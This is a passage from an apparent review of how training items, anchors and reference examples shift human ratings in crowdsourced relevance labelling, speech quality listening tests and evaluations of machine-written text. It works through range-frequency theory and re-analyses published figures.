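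The mix also affects which spammers pass the training. Suppose the pass mark is 14 out of 20 (Le and colleagues don't report the real one) and the gold items are drawn at random from the group's mix. Someone who always answers "Not Matching" then has a 97% chance of passing in group 5, but only about 3.5% in group 3. Someone who always answers "Matching" has a 71% chance of passing in group 1, and then gets every "Not Matching" result in the test set wrong. Only two of the 27 people who did the training in group 3 failed it, so workers who always gave the same answer were probably few. But if two of the 19 who passed in group 1 always answered "Matching", that would explain about two-thirds of the difference in average recall between groups 1 and 5, even if no honest worker had learned anything about how common each answer was.

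Workers also got different amounts of practice with "Not Matching", the hardest label to understand because people have to reject products that are plainly related to the query. On average, the 20 entry items included fewer than two such cases in group 1 and about 17 in group 5. Some of the rise in recall may therefore come from a better grasp of the rule. Recall was 12 points higher in group 5 than in group 1, but workers wrongly applied the label to only slightly more of the other results (about 37%, compared with 34%, estimated from the averages). That difference should have been much larger if group 5 had simply been readier to say "Not Matching". Learned expectation better explains the majority votes in groups 3 and 5, since the two groups did equally well on the common label and differed on the rare ones.

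Chance is also a plausible explanation for the difference. Le and colleagues report no significance tests. If the two majority votes were independent samples of 600 results, a difference of 16 or more would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Both groups labelled the same results, which makes a real difference easier to detect, but the labels came from very few people. In group 5, 17 workers supplied about 3,000 judgments, an average of about 176 each, so one or two unusual workers could change the outcome.

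The groups were also not fully comparable. The software assigned workers at random but stopped sending them to a group once it had enough judgments, so late arrivals went to whichever groups were still open. Some workers may also have remembered earlier versions of the job, in which about 80% of the results were "Matching". Training would have had to correct their expectation of a similar mix, so the best mix for newcomers could be different.

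### Later experiments on answer frequencies

Le and colleagues planned more experiments to validate their results, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the four-label task. In 2011, Kazai, Kamps and colleagues followed up the experiment in *Crowdsourcing for Book Search Evaluation* by testing whether the order of pages mattered. Workers, who never saw the right answers, judged ten book pages at a time for whether they helped to confirm or refute a claim. The pages appeared either in random order or with a page known to be relevant first and the rest in decreasing order of expected relevance.

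Random order gave better labels than sorted order. In the simpler of two task designs, workers agreed with the reference judgments on whether a page was relevant 58% of the time with random order and 49% with sorted order. In the stricter design, the figures were 73% and 65%, but the two orders covered different topics. The study shows that workers respond to patterns even without feedback, though the researchers did not vary the mix of answers in training.

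The closest test of the 2010 idea is reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026). It used DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, a cancerous type. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a probability. A third of the images were gold items, on which participants received feedback. Blasts made up 20% of the ordinary images for everyone. They also made up 20% of the gold items for 150 participants, but 50% for the other 140.

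When 20% of the gold items were blasts, participants missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the ordinary images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, and the two error rates were much closer together. Le and colleagues had proposed this effect, and here it appeared with far more workers and a single change in the mix. It is also a sensible response to the rules, because only gold items counted toward the prizes and participants couldn't pick them out before answering. Their best strategy was to answer as if every image came from the gold set. The workers in 2010 had a similar incentive, because their accuracy on gold items decided whether they could continue.

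Majority voting doesn't reliably remove an expectation that all the judges share. If each of three judges is right with probability $p$ and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. Epping and colleagues found this in older data from students who knew that only 10% of the cells in front of them were blasts. The students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more.

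An entry quiz can shift later ratings only if its effect outlasts the quiz. In Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, 803 people on the same app sorted pictures of skin lesions into moles and melanomas, in blocks of 80. Melanomas made up 20% or 50% of a block, and some blocks came with feedback. After a block with feedback, people were less willing to call a lesion a melanoma in the next block if the first had few melanomas, and more willing if it had many. Their threshold, the amount of evidence they wanted before saying "melanoma", had moved, but their ability to tell the two apart barely changed.

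The shifts were modest, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. They were as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and Wolfe found no sign that they faded over hours or a day. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next block.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, saw the same persistence in twelve novices. The novices first worked with feedback while blasts became rare, then without feedback on 120 images, half of which showed blasts. They stayed reluctant to say "blast" throughout the second set. All of them had trained on clear-cut cells and then on harder ones, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the clear-cut training.

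Feedback can reverse the direction of the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people decided whether dots ranging from blue to purple were blue. When blue dots became rarer, people who got feedback became stricter about what counted as blue, while those without it became more lenient. This is another reason to expect hidden gold items and quiz questions with explained answers to affect later judgments differently.

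### Gold items at the ends of the scale

The four labels in the 2010 experiment are categories, not a rating scale, but all except "Spam" have a rough order: "Matching" (the product the shopper wanted), "Not Matching" (a related product) and "Off Topic" (an unrelated product). In group 1, 92% of the gold items belonged at the two ends of this order, compared with 16% in group 5. The experiment therefore comes close to testing gold items with extreme answers, although it was not designed to.

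Le and colleagues don't report how often workers chose each label, but the averages allow an estimate:

$$\text{share labelled "Not Matching"} \approx \frac{0.8267 \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

This gives 64% for group 1 and 75% for group 5. The remaining answers were at the ends of the scale, apart from any labeled "Spam", and made up about 36%, 34%, 31%, 28% and 25% for groups 1 to 5. Only 17% of the test results belonged at the ends. Workers whose training items were mostly at the ends used the ends more, but a change of 76 percentage points in training changed the share of their answers at the ends by only about 11 points.

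This is suggestive evidence at best. Differences in how much practice workers got or in which workers passed could have produced the same pattern, and most of the extra answers may have gone to "Matching", which would be a shift toward only one end of the scale. The labels also had definitions, so a worker who called an iPhone case "Matching" was wrong, whereas a judge who calls one decent text "clearly" better than another has only used the scale differently.

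Still, if judges learn from training how often each answer is correct, those who get feedback on pairs of human and random text should use "somewhat" and "no difference" less in the real task, because the right answer for such pairs is always "clearly". None of the five groups in 2010 had a mix this lopsided.

The prediction could fail because random text is easy to recognise. The gold items in 2010 came from the same collection as the test results, so workers could not tell them apart. A judge who sees a string of random words knows it is a test, and may learn one set of answer frequencies for tests and another for real pairs. Clear-cut examples may also have the opposite effect and move ratings toward the middle, but the experiments on answer frequencies cannot measure this because their gold items were about as hard as the rest of the work.

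### Balanced or representative gold items

CrowdFlower is now part of Appen, whose current advice on the mix broadly agrees with the 2010 conclusion. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends about equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers for a yes-or-no job. It also recommends test questions that workers can't distinguish from the rest of the data and that are hard enough to test them, and random text meets neither requirement.

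In its *How to* guide on making test questions from items that earlier workers agreed on, Appen warns that a test set made only of easy items can lack variety in its answers and difficulty. It therefore recommends using them only to supplement a set that already has a good range. But it also asks for a mix of answers that reflects the dataset and, in the next sentence, praises an even mix. Appen's *Quality Flow Test Questions* (2024), which covers comparisons of generative models' outputs, also recommends both. If 95% of the data should get the answer "Yes", a representative set of 100 questions has five "No" answers and an even set has 50.

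For search relevance, the kind of job that Le and colleagues studied, Appen suggests a minimum accuracy of 70% on test questions but gives no advice on the mix of correct answers. With a representative mix like the one Le and colleagues used, a worker who always answered "Not Matching" would usually pass. *How to check Tolokers*, a guide from another crowdsourcing company, Toloka, recommends that at least 1% of tasks be control questions and doesn't mention the mix either.

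Epping and colleagues suggest using separate sets for teaching and measuring. Workers get feedback on a balanced set, or on whatever mix counteracts the mistakes that matter most. A second set, with the same mix as the real data, measures their accuracy. If workers don't see the answers to the second set, it shouldn't shift their thresholds much, judging by Wolfe's blocks without feedback.

A team that can build only one set of gold items can balance it and correct the score afterwards. Suppose a worker gets 80% of the "Not Matching" gold items right and 60% of the others. The worker's raw score on an evenly split set is 70%. Weighting the two rates by how common the items are in the real data gives $0.8267 \times 80\% + 0.1733 \times 60\%$, or about 76.5%.

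Balancing a five-point scale is harder because it requires gold items whose right answer is "somewhat better", and reasonable people disagree about those. For subjective scales, Appen recommends accepting more than one answer, such as both "Slightly Positive" and "Highly Positive" for the same tweet. This is fairer to honest workers, but they then can't learn from the feedback where one answer ends and the other begins. A worker who marks every mildly pleasant tweet "Highly Positive" is never corrected on these questions.

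## Speech listening tests: how the best and worst samples set the scale

Speech researchers have varied how good the best and worst samples in a test are, whereas the experiments on answer frequencies varied how often each answer was right. Speech researchers usually use the mean opinion score (MOS), which is the average of listeners' ratings of a clip's quality from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction* (Akrami and Gamper, 2022) describes this procedure and a way to adjust for harsh or lenient raters.

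A synthetic voice's score in a listening test depends heavily on the other voices in the test. Listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, however much the voices actually differ in quality. This is called range-equalizing bias. Even if every voice in a test is good, the worst ones still get low marks.

### The same voices in different company

In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured how large this effect can be. They started from an existing test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 systems, including recordings of real people. Most of the systems either read text aloud or made one speaker sound like another, and they spanned more than a decade of progress. Cooper and Yamagishi sorted the systems by score and ran four new tests on the same recordings, each time keeping roughly the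 better half of the previous set. New listeners rated the clips on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", each taking part in only one test.

The last two columns of the table cover the 11 systems that appeared in every test. Five of the 11 were natural speech. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest fall in any system's score | Rank correlation with original test | Significant differences (of 55 pairs) |
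|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | – | – | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 25 |

In each new test, at least one system's score fell by about a point on a scale that spans four points. Systems that ranked low in a test lost the most, while the scores of the best ones barely changed, and the largest rise was 0.15. No listener in the original test gave a 1 to any sample from the top 11 systems, but many listeners in the smallest test did.

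The rank correlation was only 0.31, but the systems that changed places were ones that the original listeners had not reliably told apart. The original test had found only two reliable differences among the top 11 systems, and both pairs kept their order. The narrower tests separated the top systems better. Extra data was not the only reason, since the test with 93 systems found 11 significant differences with fewer than half as many ratings per system.

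The largest fall, 1.28 points, is harder to interpret. It belongs to a system from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis contest. In the test with 23 systems, it had already lost 0.89 points and ranked last among the synthetic voices. Removing 12 systems that listeners preferred to it should not have lowered its score, yet it lost another 0.39. The panels were small, at 48 and 24 people, and Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the system's original score was unreliable. They also found no tendency for the largest fall to grow as the tests got narrower. About one point is therefore a safer estimate of how far a score can drop.

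Adding better systems to a test also lowers the other systems' scores. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier study in which listeners re-rated three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order, but their scores fell by a full point, and the difference between two of them was no longer significant. Something similar may have happened to Google's Tacotron 2. Its published score was 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022, although the listeners, sentences and training data also differed.

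*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025), which gives guidelines for reviewers, recommends comparing a system with a competitor in the same listening test, because a score from another paper comes from a different context.

### Parducci's range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed a theory in the 1960s that explains much of this. People judge an item partly by where it lies between the lowest and highest items they have in view, and partly by its rank among them. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, which applies the theory to student satisfaction, calls these the range principle and the rank principle. The judgment $J_i$ of item $i$ is a weighted average of the two:

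$$J_i = w R_i + (1-w) F_i, \qquad R_i = \frac{x_i - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}, \qquad F_i = \frac{r_i - 1}{n - 1}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the perceived quality of the item, $r_i$ is its rank counted from the bottom, and $n$ is the number of items. The weight $w$ lies between 0 (only rank matters) and 1 (only the position in the range matters). *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a study of satisfaction with pay, lists earlier support for the theory from judgments of wages, personalities and the sweetness of drinks.

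Suppose a listener hears five clips with perceived qualities of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and $w$ is 0.5. The clip at 55 is three-quarters of the way up both the range and the ranking, so $J$ is 0.75. On a five-point scale, $1 + 4J$ gives a rating of 4.0.

Adding a terrible clip at 0 and a perfect one at 100 puts the clip at 55 only 55% of the way up the range. It ranks fifth of seven, so $F$ is 4/6, or about 0.67. The average is 0.61, and the rating falls to 3.4. The table shows the same calculation for all five clips.

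| Quality of clip | Rating among the five clips | Rating after adding clips at 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 45 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 55 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The ordinary clips keep their order but move toward the middle, and the gap between the best and worst of them shrinks from 4 points to about 1.7. Adding only the terrible clip would raise the clip at 55 to 4.4, while adding only the perfect clip would lower it to 2.7. These shifts match the direction of the speech results, where good systems scored lower when the researchers removed the bad ones, and old systems scored lower beside better new ones.

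The weight changes the size of the shift but not its direction. After both additions, the clip at 55 gets 3.2 if only range matters and 3.7 if only rank matters. Repeating the extreme clips increases the shift through the rank term, and with five copies of each, the rating at equal weights falls to about 3.2.

Cooper and Yamagishi noticed that listeners in the narrow tests gave 1s to the worst samples but still chose high ratings more often than low ones. They took this as a sign that people keep some sense of absolute quality. They may be right, but the theory can also explain the pattern without an absolute standard. If most of the clips lie near the top of the quality range, as seems likely when five of the 11 systems are natural speech, the formula gives many high ratings.

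### MUSHRA's reference and anchors

When listeners stretch the rating scale to fit the samples they hear, one remedy is to include the same very good and very bad samples in every test. The best-known version is MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"), which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standardised for sound systems of intermediate quality. The current standard is the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015).

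In each trial, a listener can switch freely between several versions of the same short recording and scores each from 0 to 100. One version, labelled as the reference, is the unprocessed original. The unlabelled versions are the outputs of the systems under test, a second copy of the original, and two deliberately damaged copies called anchors. The low anchor contains no sound above about 3.5 kHz, which makes it muffled, and the middle anchor cuts off at 7 kHz.

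These hidden copies also help to catch bad listeners. The ITU's rule is to exclude anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the recordings, or who scores the middle anchor above 90 that often. But if more than a quarter of the listeners score the middle anchor above 90 on a particular recording, the filter may not have damaged that recording much, so nobody should be excluded because of their scores on that recording.

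The ITU says the main purpose of the anchors is "stable use of the subjective rating scale". Listeners who can refer to the same good and bad examples should mean roughly the same thing by a score of 60. For the same reason, the ITU requires listeners to hear the full range of impairments in a training session before they start.

The ITU also warns that anchors can affect the results. It advises that, compared with the standard anchors, new ones should sound more like the systems under test and should lead listeners to use more of the scale when rating those systems. Range-frequency theory gives a reason for this advice. An anchor far worse than anything else in the trial takes up the bottom of the scale, so the ratings of the real systems crowd together above it.

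Fixed anchors don't fully stabilize the scale. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment in which researchers kept the MUSHRA anchors constant and changed the other samples. Scores still depended on whether most of those samples were good or bad. The anchors fixed the two ends of the range but not an item's rank among the other samples.

### A higher and a lower anchor compared

The most direct test of how an anchor affects other ratings is in *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025), which proposes a version of the listening test in which listeners rate one system at a time, always beside the same reference and anchor. One experiment tested four good speech codecs (programs that compress speech for transmission) with two different anchors, made with the widely used codec Opus at 6 and 9 kilobits per second. The two anchors differ greatly in quality. In example results for the same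 kind of test, *Test Battery for Opus ML Codec Extensions* (Lechler and Wojcicki, 2025) reports scores of 24.0 for Opus at the lower rate and 56.2 at the higher one.

With the better anchor, the four codecs got lower scores, and the differences among three of them grew. The range term implies this result, since a better anchor narrows the range from below. The worse anchor had therefore pushed all four codecs up the scale and those three closer together.

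The gap between the two best codecs shrank with the better anchor, although a narrower range should have widened it. Lechler and Balić think the sharp contrast with the reference, which had a wider range of frequencies than the codecs, may have hidden the difference. The anchor also changed the order of two codecs. Stablecodec scored below ESC with the low anchor when listeners rated one system at a time, and above it with the high anchor. A repeat of the low-anchor test gave the same result. Lechler and Balić suspect the low anchor's particular flaws were responsible but have no full explanation. In the worked example above, extreme clips compress the ratings without changing their order, so the formula can't account for this reversal.

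In a draft for the body that sets internet standards, Lechler and Wojcicki nevertheless propose using the method to evaluate new versions of Opus. They argue that a fixed reference and anchor make the scores more stable than a mean opinion score (MOS), which depends on what else is in the test. The anchor's effect on the scores matters less if every system is tested with the same anchor.

### Training clips and gold clips in P.808

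Listeners in a MUSHRA test hear the anchors while rating. Crowdsourced speech tests are more like the text evaluations described earlier, because listeners hear the extreme samples during training or mixed in with ordinary ones. The ITU's standard for such tests is P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (second edition, 2021).

*Towards speech quality assessment using a crowdsourcing approach* (Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues, 2020) summarises the first edition's procedure. After a qualification job, workers rate a set of training clips that cover the test's full range of quality. The clips come in random order, and the researcher must not suggest how good any of them is. Ideally, workers repeat the training after 60 minutes. The gold items that the standard recommends during the rating job are attention checks called trapping clips, in which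 a voice interrupts the speech and tells the listener to choose a particular answer.

Microsoft's version adds gold clips whose quality is obvious, such as perfectly clean speech or a very poor recording. Reddy, Gopal and colleagues (2020) used it in *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* to judge a contest for software that removes background noise from calls. Each group of about ten clips that workers rated included a trapping question and a gold clip. These served to remove spam, whereas Reddy and colleagues give the purpose of the training clips as "anchoring".

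Gold clips seem to identify unreliable work. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, ran the same test on five days with different workers each time. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, scores from the five runs agreed at 0.705 for submissions that passed the gold clip and 0.063 for those that failed it. Because the groups differed in size, Naderi and Cutler caution against reading the gap as the exact benefit of the check. The comparison also doesn't show how the gold clip affected the ratings of workers who passed, because everyone heard one.

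Lechler and Balić also ran P.808 tests, with one low-quality and one high-quality gold clip among every 20 clips to be rated. They suggest that these clips, together with the training, helped listeners use the scale consistently in one of their experiments. They did not test this explanation, because they had no group without gold clips.

The results of the noise-suppression contest give a rough idea of whether gold clips keep the scale from shifting. In the first round, workers rated 28 entries and the unprocessed noisy recordings, which averaged 3.01. A second round covered only the top seven entries, and the researchers pooled those entries' ratings from both rounds. The published average for the unprocessed recordings was then 2.85, and the winner's had fallen from 3.61 to 3.52. A stricter group of workers could have lowered all the scores, but that alone would not explain why all seven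 entries increased their leads over the unprocessed recordings, by 0.03 to 0.08 points. The change fits the rank term better. With the weakest entries gone, the unprocessed recordings ranked lower among the clips that workers heard, and gold clips at both ends could not prevent that. The shifts are much smaller than in Cooper and Yamagishi's tests, but the two designs differ too much to attribute this to the gold clips.

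### Opposite predictions for clear-cut examples

When a judge compares two texts, the relevant range is the range of differences in quality. Suppose the ordinary pairs in a task differ by at most 20 points in either direction, and a judge sees a pair in which text A is better by 10. That difference lies three-quarters of the way from "B is better by 20" to "A is better by 20", so judged by range alone, it gets 4 out of 5, or "somewhat A". If gold items have shown the judge human text beating random text by 90 points, with the human text sometimes as A and sometimes as B, the same pair lies only 56% of the way up the range and gets 3.2, which rounds to "no difference".

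Range-frequency theory predicts that clear-cut examples, by widening the range of examples, lower the share of ratings at the ends of the scale. But the experiments on answer frequencies suggest that a judge who learns from feedback that "clearly" is usually the right answer would use the ends more. The DialoGPT paper suggests that clear-cut cases may have pushed results toward the extremes, which conflicts with range-frequency theory unless learning outweighed the effect of the wider range.

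Which effect is stronger may depend on whether workers get feedback. P.808 forbids researchers to hint at the quality of the training clips, so workers hear the range without learning which answer is usually right. A researcher could separate the two effects by showing one group of judges the clear-cut pairs without answers, a second group the same pairs with answers, and a third group no such pairs. The pull toward the middle should appear in the first group, and any learned preference for the ends should appear as a difference between the first two groups.

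The speech results may also overstate how much extreme examples shift ratings of text. A codec at a low bit rate sounds like a worse version of the systems under test, and the ITU wants anchors to resemble those systems. A string of random words doesn't resemble a chatbot's reply in the same way, so judges may treat it as a different kind of thing. If they do, they would keep their old range, and their ratings of ordinary pairs would not change.

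## Experiments that showed judges an example before they rated machine-written text

In speech tests, a very good or very bad sample changed the scores of the samples around it. Three experiments from 2020 and 2021 looked for similar effects in people who judge machine-written text. An example can shift the average rating, make judges more accurate or change what they compare a text with, without raising the endpoint share (the share of ratings at either end of the scale). If ten judges move from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale, the average rises by a point and the endpoint share stays at zero. The endpoint share can also rise from zero to 100% while the average stays at 3, if five of the judges move from 3 to 1 and the other five from 3 to 5.

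### A reference reply marked 100

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 Mechanical Turk workers to rate three chatbots' replies to Reddit conversations. Each worker rated 50 sets of replies for readability (whether they were fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether they fitted the conversation). Workers could enter any number as a rating, a method called magnitude estimation.

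Forty-one of the workers also saw the reply that a person had posted in the original conversation, with a score of 100 for both qualities. The other 36 saw neither. The researchers also varied whether workers answered the two questions on one screen or on separate screens, and randomly assigned workers to the four combinations.

The consistency figures in the table are intraclass correlations. They are close to 1 when workers agree on which replies deserve high ratings and close to 0 when they don't.

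| Questions | Measure | No reference | Reference marked 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one screen | Average rating | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| | Consistency, readability | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| | Consistency, coherence | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| On separate screens | Average rating | 61.3 | 69.0 |
| | Consistency, readability | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| | Consistency, coherence | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Ratings moved toward 100 in both layouts. Santhanam and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. However, the scale had no fixed ends, so workers who saw no number had to decide for themselves whether a decent reply should get 7, 50 or 500. Part of the shift may therefore come from workers using the number to infer the scale the researchers had in mind.

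Consistency improved in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the fourth. This doesn't show that workers judged better, because the researchers had no independent measure of which ratings were right, and they suspect that anchoring may have caused the gain.

The size of the effect also depends on a few workers. In the one-screen layout, workers who finished faster than average gave nearly the same ratings without the reference (71.2) as with it (73.5), while slower workers averaged 39.7 without it and 72.4 with it. The paper gives conflicting counts of fast and slow workers, but only a split of 11 fast and 7 slow would produce the overall average of 58.9 without the reference. Nearly all of the 14-point difference therefore comes from low ratings by seven slow workers. With separate screens, the reference again made little difference to fast workers (62.0 and 64.0) and a large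 difference to slow workers (58.8 and 83.0). However, one group had only four slow workers and the other had five. Fast workers may have ignored the reference, or a few slow workers may have been harsh raters.

If the reference reply acted only as a very good example, range-frequency theory predicts that it would lower the ratings of everything else, yet those ratings rose. The label of 100 could explain the rise, but every worker who saw the number also saw the reply, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't measure endpoint share, because a scale that accepts any number has no endpoints.

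### Practice rounds before telling human text from GPT-3

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had workers on the same platform read five passages each and guess whether a person or a machine wrote each one. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes. About half came from people and the rest from a language model, either GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3. Workers chose from four answers, which were "definitely human-written", "possibly human-written", "possibly machine-generated" and "definitely machine-generated".

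Without training, 780 workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it came from GPT-3, which is no better than tossing a coin. The researchers then recruited 1,170 new workers for the GPT-3 version and gave each of them one of three kinds of training:

- **Instructions:** workers read a note advising them to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style.
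- **Examples:** workers did three practice rounds of the task and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each.
- **Comparison:** workers saw the same three passages, each beside a passage from the opposite source, and guessed which of the two came from the machine. They also got the correct answer and the explanation.

The table averages the results for the three kinds of text. Each row covers 390 workers and 1,950 answers.

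| Training | Correct | Answered "human" | Answered "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 64.6% | 50.3% |
| Instructions | 52% | 62.7% | 49.2% |
| Examples | 55% | 55.6% | 64.7% |
| Comparison | 53% | 52.2% | 53.5% |

Practice with examples was the only training that significantly improved accuracy, and the gain was small. It came mostly from stories, where accuracy rose by almost nine percentage points, compared with two for news. The gain was not significant for any of the three kinds of text on its own. Workers did start to pay more attention to content. In a sample of their explanations, the share of remarks about content rose from about 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%.

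The last column is the endpoint share, because both "definitely" answers are at the ends of the scale. Clark and colleagues present it as a measure of confidence and report no significance test for it. It rose by 14 points after practice with examples. A cautious test counts each worker's five answers as a single observation, since a confident person may say "definitely" every time. The standard error of the difference is then

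$$\sqrt{\frac{0.503 \times 0.497}{390} + \frac{0.647 \times 0.353}{390}} \approx 0.035,$$

so the rise is about four standard errors, far too much to put down to chance.

The untrained group did the task first, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. But if a change in the pool of workers had caused the rise, the other trained groups should have shown it too. The share hardly changed in the group trained with instructions, and it rose by only three points in the comparison group, which saw the same passages and explanations as the examples group.

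The feedback probably explains this difference. A screenshot of the examples training shows the label "Correct Answer" beside "Definitely machine-generated". If the other practice rounds did the same, each worker learned three times in a row that the right answer was at one end of the scale. Workers in the comparison group only picked one of two texts, so their feedback did not teach them to prefer "definitely" to "possibly". This fits the experiments on answer frequencies, in which people came to expect the answers that had been right during training.

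After training, workers said "definitely" 14 percentage points more often but were right only about five points more often, so better discrimination explains little of the rise. Before training, the share of "definitely" ratings was almost the same for GPT-2 (51.2%) as for GPT-3 (50.3%), although workers could distinguish only GPT-2 from human text. How often people said "definitely" seems to have depended more on their habits than on how clear the evidence was.

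This is the best evidence so far that training can push answers to the ends of a scale, but the examples were not clear-cut. The researchers collected them the same way as the test passages, which untrained workers could not tell apart. Clear-cut examples, such as pairs of human and random text, could have a stronger or weaker effect.

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment with the same four answers. The first raters were crowd workers, who cast over 70% of their "definitely" votes for "human" although half of the passages came from GPT-2. The researchers then walked a group of university students through ten examples. The students split their "definitely" votes almost evenly, with 52.1% for "human", and were right over 70% of the time on the longest passages, compared with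 about half the time for the crowd workers. The students used the two ends of the scale more evenly, but these percentages don't show whether they used them more often. Some of the improvement may also be due to the change from crowd workers to students.

### Human stories beside GPT-2 stories

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, studied what happens when judges can see a human text next to the machine's. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with the opening of a story by a Reddit user, and had a version of GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. No story was longer than 150 words. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

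Only the ends of the scale had labels, "lowest" and "highest", so workers had to decide for themselves what 2, 3 and 4 meant. Labelling only the ends is common. In the researchers' survey of 45 papers from 2018 to 2020, 19 of the 24 that used a five-point scale did this.

One group of workers saw only GPT-2 stories. A separate group saw the GPT-2 story and the human story for the same prompt on one page and rated both. The table shows the ratings of the GPT-2 stories, with standard deviations in brackets.

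| Quality | GPT-2 alone | GPT-2 beside human story | Human story on the same page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.94 (0.93) | 3.82 (0.90) | 3.83 |
| Coherence | 3.82 (1.12) | 3.39 (1.10) | 3.83 |
| Relevance | 3.44 (1.41) | 2.70 (1.26) | 3.49 |
| Likability | 3.42 (1.25) | 2.99 (1.14) | 3.48 |

When other workers rated the human stories alone, the scores were close to those GPT-2's stories got alone. For relevance, human stories got 3.46 to 3.71, depending on the day of the test, and GPT-2's got 3.44. When workers rated the two side by side, the gap in relevance widened to 0.79 because GPT-2's score fell, while the human stories scored about as well as they had alone. Karpinska and colleagues explain that workers who see only incoherent stories may become more generous, and that seeing a human story reminds them what a good one looks like.

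Some of the fall could come from using a different group of workers. When the researchers repeated the test of human stories on three days, with new workers each time, average likability varied by up to 0.36 and average relevance by up to 0.25. GPT-2's fall of 0.43 in likability is therefore not much larger than the variation between groups, but its fall of 0.74 in relevance is much larger. Differences between groups don't affect the gaps between human and GPT-2 stories on the same page, because the same people rated both.

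The researchers don't report how often workers chose 1 or 5, but the averages and standard deviations set limits on it. Let $m$ be the average, $s$ the standard deviation, $e$ the share of ratings at 1 or 5, and $f$ the share at 2 or 4. Ratings at the ends are two points from the middle of the scale, so they contribute 4 to the average squared distance from the middle, and ratings of 2 or 4 contribute 1:

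$$D = s^2 + (m-3)^2 = 4e + f.$$

Since $f$ is between 0 and $1-e$, the endpoint share must be between $(D-1)/3$ and $D/4$. This gives the following ranges for the GPT-2 stories:

| Quality | Endpoint share, alone | Endpoint share, beside human story |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 25–44% | 16–37% |
| Coherence | 31–48% | 12–34% |
| Relevance | 39–55% | 23–42% |
| Likability | 25–43% | 10–32% |

The ranges overlap, so the endpoint share may not have fallen. But ratings were closer to the middle on all four qualities when a human story was on the page, so a large rise in the endpoint share is unlikely. The human stories changed what workers compared GPT-2 with, and ratings moved down from the top of the scale without clustering at the bottom.

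Karpinska and colleagues also gave the stories to three English teachers, who rated the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later. The teachers rated the human stories clearly higher even without seeing the two kinds side by side, with average relevance scores of 3.82 for the human stories and 2.54 for GPT-2's. Three other teachers, hired through a freelance platform, also rated the human stories higher. Expertise may not be the only reason, because each teacher had read 200 human stories before the first GPT-2 story, whereas most of the crowd workers rated only one or two stories in all. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle into the scale and had to readjust when the GPT-2 stories began.

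By the same calculation, the teachers put between 48% and 61% of their relevance ratings for GPT-2 at the ends of the scale, more than the crowd workers who saw both stories could have put there. The teachers also agreed with one another far more, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54, compared with 0.06 for those workers. They found relevance the easiest quality to judge in GPT-2's stories, many of which soon went off topic. A story unrelated to its prompt deserves a 1 for relevance, so frequent ratings at the ends of the scale can reflect good judgment.

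### Reviewers' own first scores

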